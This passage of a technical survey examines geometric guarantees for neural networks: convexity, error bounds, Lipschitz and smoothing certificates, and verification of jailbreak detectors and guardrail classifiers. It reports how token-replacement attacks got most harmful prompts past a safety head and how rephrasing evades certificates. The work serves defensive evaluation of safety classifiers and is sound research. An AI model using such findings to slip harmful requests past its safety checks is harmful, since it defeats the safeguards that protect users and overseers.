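### Convexity and human similarity judgements

A convex region may still group things in ways that people would not. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, tested how convexity relates to human judgements of similarity. They used 4.7 million answers to an odd-one-out task, in which people see three pictures of objects and choose the one that differs most. A network's choice is the picture left after pairing the two with the most similar activations. They measured how closely the network's latent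 space follows human similarity by how often its choices matched people's. Random guessing would match a third of the time, and people agree with each other 67 per cent of the time.

Dorszewski and colleagues examined the base and large versions of ViT, BEiT and data2vec, each before and after fine-tuning, for a total of twelve image models. They computed graph scores for 27 broad categories, using 100 images for each. People defined these categories, so the scores describe the shape of human categories inside the network, not the shape of its decision regions.

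Convexity and agreement with people rose together through the first half of the layers. Agreement peaked near the middle of the networks and then fell. In the fine-tuned models, convexity kept rising, so the two were strongly negatively correlated in the late layers. In the pretrained models, convexity levelled off or fell, and the correlation stayed mostly positive.

To increase agreement, Dorszewski and colleagues then fitted an affine transformation of the activations that made the network's similarities match the human answers as closely as possible, and measured convexity again. In the last layer of the six pretrained models, agreement rose by 13.7 percentage points on average and convexity by 3.1. The change in convexity ranged from a fall of 1.3 points in the large ViT to a rise of 5.7 in the large data2vec. In the fine-tuned models, agreement rose by 13.0 points, but convexity fell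 slightly in most of them.

The 3.1-point rise shows that the human categories are more convex in the nearest-neighbour graph once distances follow human judgement. It does not show that better agreement with people improves decision regions, because an invertible affine transformation cannot change ordinary convexity, and a following layer could undo the transformation without changing the outputs.

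Fine-tuning that raised convexity did not reliably raise agreement. On average, fine-tuning added 26.9 points of convexity in the last layer and 0.6 points of agreement. In the large BEiT, convexity rose by 51.5 points while agreement fell by 0.7. In the base data2vec, convexity rose by 26.1 points while agreement fell by 7.4. A developer therefore cannot rely on a region's convexity to show that it matches an intended meaning, which is the first of the five steps from geometry to safety.

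### What a sampled score can support

A convexity score is an average, so it does not show how failures are distributed. A Euclidean score of 90 per cent can mean that every segment has the wrong label at one in ten of its tested points, or that a tenth of the segments have the wrong label at every tested point and the rest have no errors. A safety argument would need the distribution as well as the average.

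Even a perfect score supports only a statistical claim. A pair is a violation if at least one of its ten tested points has another label. If the true rate of violations is p, the chance of finding none in 5,000 independent pairs is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.0006. Finding none therefore gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 0.06 per cent of pairs drawn in the same way are violations.

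The calculation fails when pairs share inputs. The ImageNet validation set has 50 images per class, which form 1,225 pairs, but at most 25 of these pairs can have no image in common. If another label separates the activations of 5.8 per cent of a class's images from all the rest, about 11 per cent of all pairs in the class are violations. A sample of 50 would still contain none of these images about 5 per cent of the time, and all 1,225 pairs would then show no violations. Finding no violations in 1,225 overlapping pairs therefore cannot exclude a violation rate of 11 per cent, whereas treating the pairs as independent would suggest a limit of 0.24 per cent.

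Short stretches with another label can also lie between the tested points, since ten points leave eleven gaps on each segment, each about 9 per cent of its length. If such stretches made up a millionth of the total length of 5,000 segments, probably none of the 50,000 points would land in one.

The limit of 0.06 per cent holds only for pairs drawn by the same random procedure. It gives no guarantee about the worst point in the region, and an attacker searches for failures directly. More samples lower the limit but never bring it to zero. To cover the points that were not sampled, a verifier needs another fact about the network, such as a Lipschitz constant.

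### A bound on average error

Statistical arguments are better suited to average error, because average error is itself a rate. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit on a network's error from the arrangement of its activations. Most earlier bounds of this kind depend on properties of the weights, such as how far they can be compressed or how much noise they tolerate.

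The method uses a *nearest-neighbour rule*, which labels an input by a majority vote among the k training examples with the closest activations in the last latent space. If this simple rule does well and the network usually agrees with it, the network must do well too. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the labelled data into five parts. For each part, train a copy of the network on the other four.
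2. On the part left out, record R, the share of examples that the nearest-neighbour rule labels wrongly.
3. On the same examples, record D, the share on which the rule and the copy of the network disagree.
4. On separate inputs without labels, record S, the share on which the copy disagrees with the deployed network, which had all the data for training.

The copy can be wrong only where the rule is wrong or where the two disagree. With high probability, its error rate is therefore at most

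U(R) + U(D),

where U raises an observed rate to allow for chance. The deployed network can be wrong only where the copy is wrong or where those two disagree, so its error rate is at most

U(R) + U(D) + U(S).

The allowance comes from a standard inequality for repeated independent trials. Define the distance between an observed rate q and a true rate p as

kl(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

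U(q) is the largest p for which this distance is at most c. For the first two terms, c = [log(2KJ/δ) + log(n + 1)]/n, where n is the number of examples left out, J the number of parts, K the number of values of k the researchers try, and δ the allowed probability that the bound fails. The formula for S is similar.

In the experiments on CIFAR-10, n was 10,000, J was 5, K was 7 and δ was 0.025, which makes c about 0.0017. An observed rate of 5 per cent then gives an upper limit of about 6.4 per cent. The full bound holds with 95 per cent confidence, because the third term has its own δ of 0.025.

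Göring and colleagues computed the bound for several networks that they trained from scratch, including on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits:

| Network | Data | Test error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | MNIST | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 19.4% | 44.6% |
| Small ViT | CIFAR-100 | 37.1% | 99.3% |
| Plain feedforward network | CIFAR-10 | 44.6% | 95.5% |

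For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the new method gives 13.0 per cent, compared with 17.4 for an earlier method. The bound becomes nearly useless when the representation is poor, as with the small ViT on CIFAR-100, where the three terms were 43.7, 20.2 and 35.4 per cent. The third term means that removing a fifth of the training data changed many of the network's predictions.

The bounds were much closer to the measured error when Göring and colleagues used a frozen encoder trained on other data. There they certify the nearest-neighbour rule itself, so only the first term of the bound remains. With a large version of DINOv2, a pretrained image model, the rule's error was 0.9 per cent on CIFAR-10, against a bound of 1.4 per cent, and 20.9 per cent on ImageNet, against a bound of 23.1 per cent.

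They also applied the method to ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs for the same classes, where the rule's error was 37.5 per cent and the bound 43.0. They built and tested the rule with labelled ImageNet-V2 images, so the result is not a guarantee that carries over from ImageNet to new data. Sample size explains why the gap between error and bound is wider here, though they attribute it to the harder setting. They used a fifth of the collection's 10,000 images for evaluation, and putting 2,000 into their formula reproduces the 43.0 per cent.

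An ordinary test set would give a tighter bound on the error rate. The ResNet-50 misclassified 4.3 per cent of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Applying the same inequality directly to these errors gives an upper bound of about 5.4 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, compared with 12.4 per cent from the representation, and does not require training five extra networks. The representation-based bound is more useful for diagnosis, because its terms separate a poor arrangement of activations from unstable training. It also needs no labels beyond those of the training data.

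To test whether the arrangement of activations affects accuracy or merely accompanies it, Göring and colleagues trained feedforward networks on photographs of house numbers with an added penalty that pushed activations of the same class apart. The networks still labelled almost all the training images correctly, but their accuracy on new images fell towards the 10 per cent expected from guessing. This is stronger evidence of an effect than a correlation would be, although the penalty acted on every hidden layer and may have changed more than the quantity it targeted.

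The theorem does not require convex regions, because a nearest-neighbour rule works just as well for a class made of several separate clumps, as long as each clump contains only that class. The theorem concerns inputs drawn at random from the same source as the data, so it does not cover adversarial examples. Göring and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover robustness or the overall safety of a deployed system.

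### Geometric measures as predictors

Other researchers use geometry to predict performance without claiming a bound. *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (2025) reports that the number of separate pieces in a network's decision regions correlates with the gap between training and test performance. The paper counts these pieces in low-dimensional parts of input space, where a region can appear as several pieces even if they join up elsewhere, so its result does not conflict with the experiments that found connected regions in the full space.

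A more common measure is *effective dimension*, which estimates how many directions a set of activations spreads across. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the main directions of the set, then

effective dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Four equal variances give 4, while variances of 9 and 1 give about 1.2, because nearly all the spread lies along one line.

Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, computed the effective dimension of the final representations of 52 ImageNet classifiers. Its correlation with accuracy, controlling for model size, was 0.67 when the dimension was measured on ImageNet images and 0.75 when it was measured on CIFAR-10 images. In eight language models fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences, however, the raw correlation was −0.96, so models with a lower effective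 dimension tended to be more accurate. A threshold based on one kind of model could therefore favor the less accurate models of another kind.

Yadav also argues that the relationship is causal, citing experiments that added noise to activations. The noise raised effective dimension and lowered accuracy, but it could have done each independently. The effects also varied greatly between networks. In a ResNet-18, effective dimension rose from about 10 to 229 and accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points, while in a DenseNet-121, effective dimension rose by 666 and accuracy fell by 75.7 points. Removing minor directions from the activations lowered effective dimension slightly and left accuracy almost unchanged. This shows that the network did not need those directions, but it does not show that a lower dimension helps.

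SueYeon Chung's research group looked for geometric warning signs of failure on new kinds of data. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, treat each class as the convex hull of its activations. They ask how many dimensions a random projection must keep for a flat boundary to separate the hulls at least half the time. Their theory expresses this number as

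N = P · D / [Ψ · (1 + 1/R²)],

where P is the number of classes. D is an effective dimension that gives more weight to the points that matter for separating classes, and R measures the spread within each class relative to its centre. The *utility* Ψ lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 0 when training compresses each class almost to a point, which is more than separation requires.

Chou and colleagues trained many networks on CIFAR-10 with different settings, all reaching test accuracy between 88 and 95 per cent. They then froze each encoder and fitted a new linear layer for classes from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet that the network had not been trained on. Networks with higher D and Ψ on the original data generally did better on the new classes, while original test accuracy predicted this only weakly and inconsistently. According to the formula, a lower D makes the original classes easier to separate,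 but the same compression can discard features that a different task needs. Chou and colleagues call this overspecialisation.

The relationship holds only among trained networks of similar accuracy. Untrained networks also have a very high effective dimension, and they generalise poorly.

In a more realistic test, Chou and colleagues compared two published sets of weights, versions 1 and 2, for each of 20 ImageNet architectures. Version 2 always had the higher ImageNet accuracy. For one RegNet model, version 2 raised ImageNet accuracy from 78.0 to 80.9 per cent but lowered D from 11.1 to 8.6, and accuracy on a dataset of car models fell from 53.9 to 40.6 per cent. Across nine new datasets, choosing by the geometric measures identified the better version in 92 of 126 comparisons (73 per cent), while choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right 37 per cent of the time.

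Those two percentages have different bases. The 126 comparisons cover the 14 architectures for which the measures gave a clear result, while 37 per cent corresponds to 67 of the 180 comparisons for all 20. Always choosing version 1 would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons, or 67 per cent. The geometric measures' whole advantage over this rule comes from one architecture, a WideResNet for which they correctly pointed to version 2. The test shows clearly that ImageNet accuracy can mislead, but it is weak evidence that geometry identifies the cases where it does.

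The measures also did not carry over to a different kind of change in the data. When Chou and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on noisy, pixelated and otherwise corrupted versions of images from the original classes, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor of performance, though it was not always reliable.

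## From distance to a boundary in latent space to a guarantee about inputs

An activation's margin is its distance to the boundary, so every activation closer than that lies on the same side. With a Lipschitz constant for the encoder, this guarantee extends to every input close enough to the original. This move from activations to inputs is the third of the five steps from geometry to safety. Sampling cannot give such a guarantee because a failure could lie between the samples.

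### The distance to a boundary

If the network gives z the label i, the gap between the final-layer score aᵢ(z) = wᵢ·z + bᵢ and that of a rival class j is

aᵢ(z) − aⱼ(z) = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·z + bᵢ − bⱼ.

Moving z by a vector d changes the gap by (wᵢ − wⱼ)·d. For a d of a given length, the gap shrinks fastest when d points directly against wᵢ − wⱼ, and it then falls by ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ times the length of d, where ‖·‖ stands for the length of a vector. The shortest move that closes the gap therefore has length

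(aᵢ(z) − aⱼ(z)) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖.

Suppose the gap is 2 and the weight difference is (3, 4). The length of (3, 4) is 5, so the boundary is 2/5 = 0.4 away.

The margin is the smallest such distance over all rivals. The nearest boundary may not belong to the class with the second-highest score. A rival with a score gap of only 1 and a weight difference of length 1 is at distance 1, further away than the rival in the example. The margin is also small in thin convex regions such as the slab described earlier.

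### From a latent distance to an input radius

An encoder h has Lipschitz constant L if, for all inputs x and x′,

‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

If the margin of h(x) is m and x′ is closer to x than m/L, the two activations are less than m apart, so they lie in the same decision region and x′ gets the same label as x. With a margin of 0.4 and a Lipschitz constant of 20, no change to the input smaller than 0.4/20 = 0.02 can alter the label.

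For images, researchers usually scale pixel values to between 0 and 1 and measure the straight-line distance between two images' lists of values. Within a distance of 0.02, an attacker can change one value by about 5 grey levels out of 255, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.09 of a level each.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on such certificates, gives a version for the whole network. If the map from input to scores stretches distances by at most a factor of L, the certified radius is the gap between the top two scores divided by √2·L. Computing it takes a single run of the network. This radius is a lower bound, so the nearest input with a different label may be much further away. A successful attack gives an upper bound, because the true radius can be no larger than the change the attack made to the input. Over a whole test set, true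 robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack (*LiST*, 2026).

### Loose bounds for ordinary networks

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) derives a faster alternative, which is to multiply the layers' constants. For a matrix, the constant is its largest *singular value*, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases distances, so its constant is 1.

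The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a valid bound but often far too large, because it is calculated as if every layer stretched the same direction as much as it can. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every distance unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 100. The excess can grow exponentially with depth. Fifty layers with a constant of 2 each give a product of about 10¹⁵, so a margin of 0.4 would guarantee a radius of only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶.

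Ordinary networks are sensitive, so a tighter calculation would not solve the problem. Brau and colleagues plot the score gap around one CIFAR-10 image for a ResNet-56, an ordinary image classifier. The gap starts at 10.2 and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so no valid certificate for this image could exceed that distance. For the same image, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24, which by the formula requires a score gap of only 0.34. A large score gap is therefore not evidence of robustness unless the Lipschitz constant is also known.

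### Networks with small constants

Developers can avoid loose bounds by limiting how much each layer can stretch distances during training. They usually do this with an *orthogonal* matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing any distance. All its singular values are 1, so the product of the layers' largest singular values is exactly 1 at any depth.

The training objective can include a penalty for stretching distances, but this does not guarantee that the network stays within the limit. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest prototype in latent space. On CIFAR-10, the trained network exceeded the target constant of 0.032 on 95 per cent of sampled pairs of images and stretched distances by a factor of 0.081 on average, so dividing a latent distance by 0.032 does not give a certified radius.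 Making the penalty a hundred times stronger reduced accuracy by 0.4 points on handwritten digits, 11 on CIFAR-10 and 46 on a small subset of ImageNet.

Other methods build the limit into the network. Some compute each weight matrix from free parameters, using a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, while others restrict every training step to orthogonal matrices. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses the second approach to train networks with up to two billion parameters. It replaces the usual convolutions, which combine neighbouring parts of an image, with shifts that preserve distances.

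Certification requires large score gaps as well as a small Lipschitz constant, so training rewards the network for keeping the correct score ahead by a set amount. However, *LiST* notes that limiting this constant often prevents a network from producing large enough gaps.

The program that computes a certificate can also be wrong. Brau and colleagues describe how Tobler and others found flaws in a widely known certifier. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42 per cent of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded. A common method for estimating the largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early makes the Lipschitz constant too small and the certified radius too large. Rounding errors also matter, particularly for networks such as LipNeXt that train in low-precision arithmetic.

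*Attention*, the operation language models use to combine information from different words, poses a further difficulty because it multiplies functions of the input by one another, and such products have no overall Lipschitz constant. The function x², for instance, stretches distances more and more as x grows. Some replacements for attention have a finite constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

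### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* needs no latent geometry and works with any classifier. It adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the classifier on every noisy copy and returns the most common label. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, restate the theorem that Cohen and co-authors proved in 2019. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two most common labels have probabilities p and q, the winner stays the same within a distance of

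(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, the radius is about 1.16.

Brau and colleagues explain this as another Lipschitz certificate. Averaging over noise smooths out sharp changes, so Φ⁻¹(p) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, however erratic the original classifier is. The guarantee applies only to the majority vote, and the original classifier remains as fragile as before.

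Nobody can compute p exactly, so the method uses a lower confidence bound estimated from samples. Hedayatnia and colleagues drew 10,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a 0.1 per cent chance that a certificate is wrong. Even if the classifier gives every copy the same label, the bound on p is then about 0.9993, which limits the radius to 3.2σ. Hu and colleagues argue that such an error rate makes smoothing unsuitable where a guarantee must be absolute, and that lowering it requires many more samples. When the labels all match, however, reducing the allowed error to one in a million lowers the limit only to about 3.0σ with the same 10,000 copies.

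Computation is a bigger problem. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, with up to 100,000 noisy copies of each image. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) reduce the computation by a factor of 85 on average compared with methods that first clean each noisy copy with an image generator.

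More noise permits larger certified radii but hides details that the classifier needs. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) lets the noise level vary between inputs. A second smoothed classifier sets the level, and the certificate holds only within the distance where that level provably stays the same. On CIFAR-10, at radii between 0.5 and 1, certified accuracy was 15.6 to 20.0 per cent higher than with earlier variable-noise methods.

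### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

The table shows some of the strongest published results for each approach. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. Ordinary accuracy is the share that the same classifier labels correctly, whether or not it certifies them.

| Method | Data | Ordinary accuracy | Radius | Certified accuracy |
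|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small constant (Hu and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 0.14 | 81.7% |
| | | 92.7% | 0.28 | 68.6% |
| | | 92.7% | 0.42 | 55.8% |
| | ImageNet | 57.0% | 0.14 | 41.2% |
| | | 41.0% | 1 | 22.4% |
| Smoothing (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 75.2% | 0.25 | 69.6% |
| | | 75.2% | 0.5 | 62.8% |
| | | 75.2% | 1 | 46.6% |
| | ImageNet | 79% | 0.5 | 74% |
| | | 79% | 1 | 64% |
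| | | 68% | 2 | 40% |

On ImageNet at radius 1, smoothing certifies almost three times as many images. The comparison is rough because Hedayatnia and colleagues started from a large pretrained classifier and tested only 100 randomly chosen images, which gives their 64 per cent result a sampling range of about 55 to 73 per cent. The difference is still far too large to be explained by sampling error. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also concludes that, across the field, smoothing scales to larger datasets and models and certifies more than exact methods do.

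The clearest drawback of a small constant is lower ordinary accuracy. The ImageNet networks of Hu and colleagues label 57 or 41 per cent of images correctly, depending on the radius they were trained for, while the fine-tuned data2vec model of the previous sections reached 84 per cent. Larger networks help at large radii, where the previous best result in Hu and colleagues' comparison was 14.2 per cent. At radius 0.14 the improvement is only from 40.7 to 41.2 per cent, although the earlier network was also trained on additional generated images.

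All these radii are small. On an ImageNet image of 150,528 values, a radius of 1 lets an attacker change every value by about two thirds of a grey level. Smoothing is also weak against larger changes spread over every pixel. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that, for natural images, smoothing may be unable to give useful certificates against an attacker who can alter every pixel by a fixed amount.

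### Contraction certificates for a safety classifier

Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, applied a related idea to *safety heads*, small classifiers that inspect a prompt before a language model answers it. A language model represents each token by a fixed list of numbers, its *embedding*. Thapliyal's basic classifier reads the embeddings u₁, u₂ and so on in order and updates an internal state x:

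xₜ = Axₜ₋₁ + Buₜ.

It computes a score from the final state and flags the text if the score is positive. An attacker may shift every coordinate of every embedding by up to δ. At each step, the matrix A carries forward the uncertainty from earlier tokens and the new token adds more. Let ‖A‖∞ be the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A. If ‖A‖∞ < 1, which Thapliyal calls the *contraction condition*, the state can never deviate in any coordinate by more than

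δ‖B‖∞ / (1 − ‖A‖∞),

however long the text. When A and B are single numbers, with A = 0.5 and B = 1, the possible deviation grows from δ to 1.5δ and 1.75δ and never exceeds 2δ. With A = 1.091 it reaches about 2,900δ after 64 tokens. A text has a certificate if the score keeps its sign over the whole range of possible deviations.

Thapliyal trained a small toxic-comment classifier with and without a penalty that pushes ‖A‖∞ below 1. The penalty lowered the norm from 1.091 to 0.999. The share of correctly classified comments with a certificate rose from 41 to 59 per cent at δ = 0.0001, and from 0.3 to 26 per cent at δ = 0.001. Small score gaps limited these shares. The average score of correctly flagged comments was only 0.14, about as large as the possible deviation at δ = 0.001.

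A classifier can be certified without contraction, although Thapliyal describes contraction as the exact threshold for certification. The classifier without the penalty violated the condition and still had certificates for 41 per cent of comments. For a text of fixed length, the classifier's score is a weighted sum of the embedding coordinates, so the largest possible change in the score for any A is δ times the sum of the absolute weights. Contraction is useful because it gives a limit that does not depend on length.

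The proof covers only this linear classifier. To detect *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, Thapliyal used a larger, nonlinear head on the embeddings of Mamba-130M, a small language model. The head detected 517 of the 520 harmful instructions in the AdvBench collection. *Logistic regression*, which draws one flat boundary through the space of averaged embeddings, detected all 520 and matched or beat the head on every measure of detection.

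Logistic regression can have a certificate, contrary to Thapliyal's view that only the nonlinear head can and that this is the head's advantage. If every coordinate of the embeddings shifts by at most δ, each coordinate of their average z also shifts by at most δ, so the logistic regression's score w·z + b changes by at most δ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …). Dividing the absolute value of the score by |w₁| + |w₂| + … gives a certified radius. Brau and colleagues call linear classifiers trivially certifiable. Thapliyal reports no certificates for the logistic regression, and the nonlinear head has none either, but certificates would be easier to obtain for the logistic regression.

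### Small changes to text

Unlike an image, a text cannot change by a tiny amount, because replacing a word moves its embedding to another word's embedding, and the points in between correspond to no text. A certificate of radius δ covers a replacement only if every coordinate moves by at most δ. Thapliyal compared δ with the distances between words in the toxic-comment classifier. A δ of 0.0001 was well below the average distance between a word and the same word with a letter missing, and 0.001 reached only the closest synonyms. The rise from 41 to 59 per cent therefore concerns changes smaller than a typical typing error makes.

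For the jailbreak head, resistance to small embedding shifts was a poor guide to resistance to token edits. An attack that moved the embeddings of 20 harmful prompts by a distance of up to 0.5 lowered their average score from 3.681 to 3.675 and got none of them past the head. When the attacker could replace whole tokens, 93 per cent of 30 plainly worded harmful prompts got through. When the attacker had access to the head's weights, all 30 did.

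Certificates can instead count changed words. The basic method hides most of the words at random, classifies what remains, and takes a majority vote over many repetitions. If an attacker has replaced d of the n words and the method keeps s, the chance that at least one replaced word remains visible is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. Otherwise the classifier sees exactly what it would have seen before the attack. The vote share of each label can therefore change by at most Δ, and a label that leads by more than 2Δ must still win. For a text of 20 words of which the method keeps 4, Δ is 0.2 for one replaced word and 0.37 for two. The label then needs a lead of 40 or 74 percentage points. For three words the required lead exceeds 100 points, so no certificate is possible.

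In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) fill the gaps left by hidden words with similar words, so that the classifier sees complete sentences. With ChatGPT-3.5, a long-superseded model, they report an average certified radius of 1.58 words for sentences from film reviews, 3.51 for news items and 1.16 for school mathematics problems, compared with 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80 when the gaps were left unfilled. The higher figures need some caution because the proof requires the filled-in words to depend only on the visible ones, whereas a synonym depends on the hidden word, which the attacker may have replaced.

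A certificate for one word covers every replacement, however different its meaning. It is therefore much stronger than a certificate for a tiny shift in an embedding, but it can also guarantee the wrong behaviour. If "good" becomes "bad" in a film review, the label should change, but the certificate guarantees that it will not. A certificate that counts only replacements also doesn't cover added or deleted words. Brau and colleagues describe a method by Abad Rocamora and co-authors that does, by measuring Lipschitz constants against the number of edits.

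### Stability without correctness

If the Lipschitz constant is valid and the program is correct, the certificate is sound. It covers every input in the certified neighbourhood, not just sampled ones, and it holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet. But it establishes only that the label is stable. Brau and colleagues point out that a model that is confidently wrong about an input will provably remain wrong throughout that neighbourhood. In the help-desk network, the politely worded poisoning request at (1, 1) is wrongly labelled harmless with a margin of 3, while the harmless message at (1, 3) has a margin of 1, so the dangerous request would receive the larger certificate.

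This limits what certificates can do for safety. They suit problems in which someone slightly alters an input whose correct label is known, such as by putting a few stickers on a road sign, and the change stays within the radius. Most harmful uses of a language model do not have this form. A person who wants dangerous instructions can rephrase the whole request or ask in another language, and the new prompt may share almost no words with any known one. A certificate around a known harmful prompt does not cover such changes, so some researchers try to certify larger regions built from many harmful prompts.

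## Certifying a classifier over a convex region of harmful prompts

Companies place *guardrail classifiers* in front of language models to catch harmful text. Such a classifier scores each text from 0 to 1 and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) enclose the activations of thousands of known harmful texts in a region and test whether the classifier flags every point in it. If it does, the guarantee covers infinitely many activations, perhaps including those of harmful texts that nobody has written yet. None of their box-shaped regions passed, mainly because the classifiers already missed some of the known harmful texts, a problem that has little to do with geometry.

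### The lowest score in a box

In these classifiers, an encoder turns a text into an activation x in the last latent space, and a final layer computes the score

f(x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

The *sigmoid* function σ maps the raw score w·x + b into the range from 0 to 1. Kezins and colleagues verify only this final layer, not the encoder, which is too deep for existing methods to give useful bounds.

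A *box* limits each coordinate of x separately, so that lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ. The lowest raw score in the box is

b + min(w₁l₁, w₁u₁) + min(w₂l₂, w₂u₂) + …,

with one term for each coordinate. The proof has three steps.

1. Each coordinate contributes its own term wᵢxᵢ to the raw score. The coordinates of a box vary independently, so the sum is lowest when every term is lowest.

2. If wᵢ is positive or zero, the term is lowest at lᵢ. If wᵢ is negative, it is lowest at uᵢ. Together these choices pick out one corner of the box, the worst corner.

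3. The sigmoid is increasing, so f is also lowest at that corner. If f exceeds the threshold there, it exceeds it everywhere in the box.

The test is exact because the worst corner is in the box, so if that corner fails, it is a counterexample. The test is also fast because, although a box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners, the formula finds the worst one by using each coordinate once.

Suppose the weights are (2, −1), the bias is −1, and the box is 1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.5. The first weight is positive and the second is negative, so the corner with the lowest score is (1, 0.5). Its raw score is 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, and the sigmoid of that is about 0.62. The box therefore passes at a threshold of 0.5 but fails at 0.8.

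A box aligned with the original axes can contain a lot of space with no activations in it. The activations (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) lie on a diagonal line, but the smallest such box around them is a square that includes (1, 3). With weights (1, −1) and bias 1, all three activations have a raw score of 1, while the corner (1, 3) has a raw score of −1. If one axis runs along the diagonal instead, the box shrinks to the segment from (1, 1) to (3, 3), and the lowest raw score is 1.

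Kezins and colleagues therefore rotate the axes to follow the main directions of the data, which they find with a singular value decomposition. They take this idea from a tool for verifying text classifiers described in *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024). If V is the rotation matrix, then (Vw)·(Vx) = w·x, so rotating both the weights and the activations leaves every score unchanged. The rotation adds no error to the calculation, but it changes which points the box contains, so it can change the verdict.

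### Three classifiers and their boxes

Kezins and colleagues trained three guardrail classifiers, starting from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. BERT and GPT-2 are old models, and none of the three classifiers is a commercial product. For the regions, they used 10,000 harmful and 100 benign texts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements about social groups.

Each classifier has two thresholds, set using 100 harmful and 100 benign texts. The standard threshold gives the best balance between catching harmful texts and not flagging benign ones. The lower threshold is the lowest score among the 100 harmful texts, so the classifier catches them all. The AUC in the table is the chance that a random harmful text scores higher than a random benign one.

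| Classifier | AUC | Standard threshold | Lower threshold | Lowest score among 10,000 harmful texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.956 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.070 |
| GPT-2 | 0.823 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.994 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.003 |

Every box failed at both thresholds, including single boxes around all 10,000 harmful activations and sets of smaller boxes around clusters of similar ones. Kezins and colleagues conclude that all three classifiers have "safety holes" that good test results had concealed.

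To test how well the regions captured harm, they also built boxes from 9,900 harmful texts and checked whether the remaining 100 harmful texts and the 100 benign ones fell inside. The single box for GPT-2 contained 83 per cent of those harmful texts, while the one for Llama contained only 23 per cent, although Llama was by far the best classifier. Dividing Llama's activations into clusters raised this to at most 28 per cent.

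The GPT-2 box also contained 44 of the 100 benign texts. Kezins and colleagues report this as a precision of 56 per cent because they define precision as the share of benign texts that the box excludes. Under the usual definition, it would be about 65 per cent. At the standard threshold, the GPT-2 classifier wrongly flagged 25 of 100 benign texts. If these are the same 100 texts, at least 19 benign texts lay inside the "harmful" box and correctly received a score below the threshold. Each counts as a counterexample, and a classifier could pass the test only by flagging them, so a failure does not always mean that the classifier misses harmful prompts.

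### Testing the corners of a convex hull

A box is a crude shape, and the natural objection is that a tighter one might have passed. The tightest convex region around the known harmful activations is their convex hull. Casadio and colleagues call it the ideal shape but use boxes because computing a hull precisely is infeasible in many dimensions. For a classifier with a linear final layer, nobody needs to compute it. Every point of the hull is a weighted average of the known activations,

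x = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λₙxₙ,

where the weights λᵢ are not negative and add up to 1. As in the argument about outputs that can never be chosen, its raw score is the same weighted average of the known raw scores, so it cannot be lower than all of them. The lowest score in the hull is therefore the lowest score of a known text, and certifying the hull amounts to running the classifier on the n texts and checking that it flags them all. The triangle of harmless activations in the help-desk network worked in the same way.

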